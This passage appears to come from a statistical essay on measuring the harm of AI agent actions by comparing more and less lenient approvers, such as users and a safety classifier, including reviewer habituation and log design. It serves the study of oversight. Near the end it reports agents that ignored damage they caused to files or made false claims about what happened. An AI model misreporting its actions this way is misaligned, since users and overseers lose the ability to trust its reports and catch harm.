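| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the classifier ranked the danger of actions as the testers did and was only stricter, it would have blocked everything they blocked. It allowed something the testers blocked in only 6 of the 806 disagreements, less than 1%.

This is weaker support for a shared ranking than it looks, because the classifier blocked so many commands that testers had few chances to block one it had allowed. Unrelated decisions would produce only about 16 such cases on average (143 × 116 / 1,053). The actual count of 6 suggests some agreement about which commands were worse, but far from perfect agreement.

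Every command in the experiment was also clearly dangerous, so it can't show how people and the classifier compare on ordinary actions. There, people may well be stricter. Users reject 3% of permission prompts, whereas auto mode blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier test. Suppose that these rates apply to 9,900 ordinary actions, and that the rates from the experiment apply to another 100 that are clearly dangerous and would do harm:

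| | Ordinary actions blocked | Dangerous actions blocked | Leniency | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 297 | 14 | 96.9% | 86 |
| Classifier | 40 | 89 | 98.7% | 11 |

The classifier is now both the more lenient approver and the better one. The leniency ratio is −75 / 182, or about −41%. This calculation is rough, because permission prompts appear for a selected set of actions, while the 0.4% covers tool calls in general. Users also reject actions for reasons other than danger, such as when Claude misunderstood what they wanted. Even so, a company that compared manual approval with auto mode across all actions could easily get a meaningless ratio, despite near-perfect agreement in the experiment.

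Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether any two testers would rank commands in the same order, or whether a tester who blocked one dangerous command would have blocked another. Testers' attention also changed during a session. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so one person's leniency can change over a day. The classifier's blocking rate did not change with session length.

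Ordinary measures of agreement don't show whether approvers rank actions the same way either. *Oversight Has a Capacity* found only moderate agreement among reviewers on the risk of agent actions. But two reviewers with the same ranking and very different cutoffs would often disagree about whether to block an action, so a low agreement score is compatible with perfect monotonicity. Agreement can also be high overall even if reviewers disagree about a few of the most dangerous actions.

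### Showing the same action to several approvers

A company can test monotonicity directly by doing what the courts with panels do. It shows a random sample of proposed actions to both A and B, records each decision separately, and then lets a random draw determine whose decision takes effect. For 1,000 actions, the invented results might be:

| | B allows | B blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A allows | 830 | 120 |
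| A blocks | 20 | 30 |

If monotonicity held, A would not block any action that B allows. Here A blocks 20 such actions, one in seven of all the disagreements. The company can check whether these 20 actions have something in common, such as a tool that A understands better.

Double review also makes the leniency ratio unnecessary for these actions. The draw will pick A for about half of the 120 actions that only A would allow, so those will run, and their outcomes give the group's harm rate directly. The same goes for the 20 that only B would allow. The harm rate remains unknown only for the 30 actions that both approvers block. If B is a classifier and A's log contains everything B needs to read, the company can run B over the log without any new reviews.

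People's decisions are harder to collect. Approvers should not see each other's answers, since the São Paulo judges disagreed much less when they voted together. They should also not know whose decision will count, or they may take less care. Some disagreement will come from approvers being inconsistent rather than ranking actions differently. The company can measure this inconsistency by showing some actions to the same approver twice, several weeks apart. Yan's experiment on permission designs included 18 identical actions, which would allow a similar comparison between participants, though not of harm.

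How much the approvers disagree also matters for predicting what would happen if the company told B to be more lenient. Suppose it tells B to allow 95% of actions, as A does. If B then made the same decisions as A, the extra 1,000 actions would cause 50 harms. But B might choose a different 1,000 from the 1,500 it now blocks, including some that A would block. From A's log, the company knows only that between 120 and 620 of every 10,000 actions are harmful. B already allows 70 of these, so the extra 1,000 could cause from 0 to 550 harms.

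*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2026) shows that assuming monotonicity among current decisions does not narrow such a range when one of the two outcomes is already known, as it is for blocked actions. B could share A's ranking today and still respond unexpectedly to the new instruction. The paper instead limits how often decision-makers would disagree after the change, using Sigstad's data on panels to choose a realistic limit. For a rule requiring stricter New York judges to match the release rates of the most lenient tenth, this limit gave an informative range, which random assignment and exclusion alone had not.

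In the agent example, suppose that if A and B were equally lenient, at most 200 of 10,000 actions would be allowed by B but blocked by A. The extra harms would then be between 0 and 250. If the limit were 20 actions, they would be between 30 and 70. Harm is so rare that even a 2% disagreement leaves a wide range. Sending B's actions to A instead avoids this problem, because A's own log shows that doing so would cause about 50 more harms per 10,000 actions.

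## Do approvers differ enough, and how many actions are needed?

Even if all four assumptions hold, chance affects the estimate. The 5% figure for approvers A and B comes from 50 extra harms, and the same comparison on new actions might give 30 or 70. The number of actions a company needs depends mainly on how much its approvers differ in leniency and how rare harm is.

### Calculating the margin of error

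If each approver gets n actions, the standard error of the leniency ratio, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is roughly

√[ (H_A × (1 − H_A) + H_B × (1 − H_B)) / n ] / (p_A − p_B)

For A and B, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 2.3% to 7.7%. The formula ignores chance variation in the leniency gap, but including it would make almost no difference here.

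Because harm is rare, a simpler version is nearly as accurate. Take the square root of all the harms under both approvers, and divide by the number of extra actions the lenient one allowed. For A and B, this gives √190 / 1,000, again about 1.4%. Here are some variations on the invented example:

| Actions per approver | Leniency gap | Harms under A and B | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
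|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 points | 120 and 70 | 5% | 1.4 points | 2.3% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 10 points | 12 and 7 | 5% | 4.3 points | −3.5% to 13.5% |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 120 and 110 | 5% | 7.5 points | −9.8% to 19.8% |
| 10,000 | 10 points | 12 and 7 | 0.5% | 0.4 points | −0.35% to 1.35% |

With 1,000 actions each, the company can't rule out that the marginal actions are harmless. If their true harm rate were 5%, the interval would exclude zero only about 20% of the time, compared with 95% of the time with 10,000 actions each.

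A small leniency gap reduces precision even more. Halving the gap widens the interval about as much as discarding three quarters of the actions. To estimate the harm rate to within one percentage point, the company would need about 73,000 actions per approver with a gap of 10 points, and about 2.2 million with a gap of 2 points.

In the last row, harm is ten times rarer. The standard error is smaller in absolute terms but larger relative to the estimate, and the interval includes zero. The company would need ten times as many actions to match the relative precision of the first row.

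Medical researchers have the same problem when they use doctors' prescribing habits as an instrument. *Power calculator for instrumental variable analysis in pharmacoepidemiology* (Walker, Davies and colleagues, 2017) gives the chance of detecting a modest drug effect in several examples. In these, a fifth of patients had a doctor who had prescribed the drug to the previous patient. When this made patients 25 percentage points more likely to get the drug, the chance of detecting the effect was 32% with 10,000 patients and 74% with 30,000. When it made them only about 6 points more likely, tripling the sample raised the chance from 7% to 10%. The paper's formula is for continuous outcomes such as blood pressure, so the formula above is the right one for a company counting harms.

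*A review of instrumental variable estimators for Mendelian randomization*, which covers studies that use genetic variants as instruments, gives a rule of thumb for sample size. Researchers divide the sample size a conventional analysis would need by the share of the variation in treatment that the instrument explains. Whether A or B reviews an action explains only about 2.8% of the variation in whether it runs, so the leniency comparison needs roughly 36 times as many actions as an experiment that allowed the same share of actions at random. But that experiment would also allow actions that every approver would block, which is a good reason to accept the larger sample.

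The company can sometimes get a more precise estimate from the same log by leaving out a category of actions that both approvers always allow. Suppose A and B both allow every email, and emails cause about 60 harms in each pile. Those harms contain no information about the marginal actions but add chance variation to both totals. Leaving out emails keeps the 1,000 extra actions and the 50 extra harms but reduces total harms from 190 to 70, which narrows the interval to between 3.4% and 6.6%. The company must define the excluded category by what the agent proposed, not by what happened afterwards.

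### How much do approvers of agent actions differ?

The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code's permission prompts is an average, so it doesn't show how much users differ in leniency. If every user approved between 94% and 100%, the gap between any two would be at most six points. If nine users in ten approved everything and the tenth approved 70%, the average would also be 97%, but the gap would be 30 points. A company should therefore check how lenient each of its approvers is before concluding that they are too similar.

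Users are much stricter about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. This leaves more room for approvers to differ, so a company might do better to compare decisions on plans. However, people may often reject a plan because it solves their problem poorly, not because it is dangerous. The marginal plans might then rarely do harm, and the company would need a very large number of them to measure how rarely. A plan also covers many actions, so the estimate would be a harm rate per plan.

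A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, which is equivalent to an approver who allows every action. But on actions that would trigger a prompt, this mode's approval rate is only three percentage points higher than the average user's. A three-point gap requires about 11 times as many actions as a ten-point gap. The independence assumption would also fail, because users choose the mode themselves.

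Differences between human approvers may soon matter less. In October 2026, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on individual and team plans. A company that relies on one classifier would have to create a leniency gap deliberately, for example by randomly assigning actions to one of two thresholds. It could then choose the size of the gap, within what it considers safe.

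### Reviewers who become more lenient

An approver's leniency can change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied how people on GitHub review pull requests from AI coding agents. A pull request is a proposal to merge a code change, so approving one is similar to allowing an agent action. The study covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests over seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of people's reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth.

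These percentages don't measure leniency in the usual sense, because a reviewer can also comment without approving or asking for changes. Reviewers explicitly asked for changes in only 11.2% of the earliest reviews and 5.6% of the latest. Over time, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest didn't change.

Of the 400 reviewers, 52 never approved anything and 5 always approved. If all 400 had approved a third of the time, at most about seven would have never approved by chance, so most of the 52 probably had a different approach. They may have been stricter, or they may have commented on code that someone else was responsible for approving.

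Yu and colleagues think habituation most likely explains the rise. Comments per review fell by 22%, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so people were not becoming more lenient overall. But the agents also received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. If the code improved, approving more of it with fewer comments would have been reasonable.

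An approver's leniency can change over time, so a company should measure it separately for each period. Suppose A allows 96% of actions in spring and B allows 88%. By autumn, B has grown used to the agent and allows 96%, while A has become cautious after an accident and allows 88%. Over the whole year, both allow 92%, so the formula divides by zero. If each approver gets 5,000 actions per season, the more lenient one allows 400 more than the other each season. If the more lenient one also has 20 more harms each season, the combined estimate is 40 / 800 = 5%.

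Changes in a reviewer's leniency over time could also be useful. One reviewer's early and late decisions may differ more than A's and B's do, but comparing them directly would mix the effect of leniency with changes in the agent and its work. A better comparison would be between a newcomer and a veteran who draw actions from the same queue on the same day. Similarly, because people pay less attention after many prompts, as Anthropic's testers did, actions could be randomly assigned to fresh or tired reviewers. Exclusion would still be a concern because the veterans on GitHub approved more but also wrote fewer comments, and a missing comment might leave a fault in code that both kinds of reviewer would approve.

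### Many approvers with few actions each

When leniency is measured by period, each measurement uses fewer actions. Reviewers in the GitHub study had a median of 17 reviews, so splitting their records in half would leave eight or nine per period. With so few reviews, the usual calculation becomes biased as well as imprecise.

An approver's measured leniency includes the decision on the action being studied. In the extreme case where each approver reviewed only one action, those who allowed theirs would have a measured leniency of 100%, and those who blocked theirs would have 0%. Comparing lenient with strict approvers would then be the same as comparing allowed with blocked actions, which the method was supposed to avoid. Because blocked actions have no recorded harm, the result would just be the harm rate of allowed actions.

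With a few more actions per approver, the estimate falls between that rate and the correct one. Suppose a company has many approvers, half of whom behave like A and half like B. The true harm rate of marginal actions is 5%, and the harm rate of allowed actions is about 1.1%.

| Actions per approver | Average estimate from the usual calculation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 3.9% |
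| 1,000 | 4.9% |

Hiring more approvers with the same caseload doesn't reduce this bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give the rule of thumb that the bias is approximately that of the simple comparison divided by the expected F statistic. F compares the differences in measured leniency with those that chance alone would produce, so an F of about 1 means the approvers may not differ at all. With 100 actions per approver in the example, F would average about 3.9, so roughly a quarter of the simple comparison's bias would remain.

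The solution is to calculate an approver's leniency for each action using only their decisions on other actions. If an approver allowed nine of ten actions, their leniency is 8/9 for each allowed action and 9/9 for the blocked one. This keeps an action's own decision and outcome out of the leniency figure used to study it.

When approvers are comparable only within groups, such as one team in one month, the analyst subtracts the group's average leniency from each approver's. But the group's average still includes the action being analyzed, which brings back a bias, usually in the opposite direction. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend the unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator (UJIVE), which leaves that action out of both the approver's leniency and the group's average.

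The choice made a large difference in their study of 32,514 patent applications by young companies. Comparing successful and unsuccessful applicants suggested that a first patent made a company 23.4 percentage points more likely to apply for another. The usual leniency calculation gave almost the same result, 23.2 points, with a standard error of 1.6. UJIVE gave 17.3 points with a standard error of 5.5. The usual calculation therefore reproduced most of the selection bias and appeared much more precise than it was.

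Researchers often discard a design if F is below 10. Chyn and colleagues advise against this because selecting studies that way can make the distortions worse. UJIVE can work with a low F if there are enough approvers. This matters little for a company with two or three automated approvers that each review thousands of actions.

### Harms that come from the same task

The standard errors above are too small if one bad task causes several harms, as the failed migration did in the earlier example. Suppose harms come in groups of five, so A's 120 harms come from 24 tasks and B's 70 from 14. If the company assigns whole tasks to approvers, the standard error rises from 1.4 to 3.1 points, and the interval runs from about −1% to 11%. The company should therefore *cluster* by task, which means treating all the actions in a task as one unit when calculating uncertainty.

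Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' rule is to cluster standard errors at the level of assignment. Under this rule, a company that draws an approver separately for every action doesn't need to cluster, even if dangerous actions tend to occur together. Some researchers cluster by approver, which is never right by this reasoning. The formal theory doesn't yet cover designs with many approvers, but the same rule seems sensible there.

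Assigning whole tasks also affects the leniency calculation. *Multidimensional clustering in judge designs* (2024) shows that with clustered data, leaving out only the case being studied doesn't remove all the bias, while leaving out its whole cluster does. An approver may block most of the actions in a risky task, so a leniency measure that leaves out only one of them still partly reflects the task's risk.

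### What the log must record

Most companies' approval logs probably lack some of what these calculations require. A sufficient log would contain the following:

| Information | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|
| Every proposed action in its original form, before any filter | To calculate leniency and harm per assigned action |
| The approver drawn, the others who could have been drawn, and whoever made the decision | To compare approvers who had the same chance of getting the action |
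| The version, instructions and threshold of an automated approver | An update can create a different approver |
| The time, the task and how many requests the approver had already handled | To measure leniency by period and cluster correctly |
| The decision, any edits and any message to the agent | To check for effects other than allowing or blocking |
| What the action changed | To identify harm |
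| Any harm found by a fixed date, and any repair | To apply the same follow-up to every approver |

The record of changes shouldn't depend on what the agent reports. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests agents in simulated workplaces, is a useful model. It stores each action, its result, a fingerprint of the system's state before and after, and a list of the differences. If an agent writes that it has shared a file, the benchmark checks whether the file's permissions changed.

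Real incidents suggest that such checks are necessary. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. In the reports of incidents or demonstrated attacks that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68% of the time and made false claims about what had happened another 11%. Users usually noticed the harm immediately, but 10% noticed only later and 8% never did. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, since most of it would never be publicly reported. A company that counts only complaints, or stops looking after a day, will miss some harms.

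### Checking the method in a simulation

In a simulation, researchers can return to a saved state and run an action that an approver blocked. This allows them to compare the leniency estimate with the true answer:

1. Save the state of the simulated system before each proposed action.
2. Assign the action to A or B at random, apply the decision and let the agent continue.
3. Calculate the leniency ratio without using any outcomes for blocked actions.
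4. Go back to each action that B blocked, find out whether A would have allowed it, and run it.
5. Compare the harm rate of the actions that A would have allowed with the leniency ratio.

In the invented example, both figures should be close to 5%. The researchers could also run the actions that both approvers would block and measure how far off the extrapolated estimate would have been. They could deliberately give B riskier tasks to test how well a balance check detects the difference. Success would show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but not that those assumptions hold in the company's own systems.

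*BLINDSPOT* already has a format for such experiments. It can start branches from a saved point with the same history, including one where the action goes ahead and one where it doesn't. Asif and colleagues distinguish branches they ran from those whose results they established by checking rules or only estimated. Only the branches they ran provide a fully independent test, because an estimated outcome may rely on the same guesses as the method being tested.

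For changes to files, a company might not need a full simulation. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. A company could run a blocked deletion there, record which files would have disappeared, and discard the change. It would still have to find out whether anyone needed those files. The method wouldn't work for an email or a leaked password, because nobody can take those back.

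#### Runs that stop too early

Simulated outcomes can be wrong too. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) copied the saved state at 1,036 decision points, tried each kind of action available to the agent, and let the agent continue. It used the 3,115 resulting outcomes to train a controller that chooses what the agent should do next.

Liu and colleagues then tried the approach on simulated customer service for shops and airlines, but stopped each branch after a fixed number of turns to save computing. The scoring software gave zero to any conversation that hadn't ended naturally. Handing the customer to a human ended the conversation immediately, so only that choice could score above zero, and the trained controller chose it in all 6,771 test decisions. They recognised that this reflected the scoring and not the controller's ability. They suggest either running every branch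 to its natural end or checking directly what each shortened branch has achieved and reporting that as partial credit.

A similar mistake would make blocked actions look safer than they are. Suppose 20 of the 50 harms from marginal actions appear only after the researchers stop the simulation, and the software counts unfinished runs as harmless. The researchers would then take 3% as the true harm rate, and a correct leniency estimate of 5% would look wrong.

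One run per action may also mislead. When Liu and colleagues repeated their labelling with different random seeds, the best choice changed at 345 of 725 decision points, even though they had set the model to minimise randomness. The best single choice across all decision points stayed the same. One run per action may therefore be enough to estimate an average harm rate over thousands of actions, but researchers should run an action several times to learn whether blocking it was justified.
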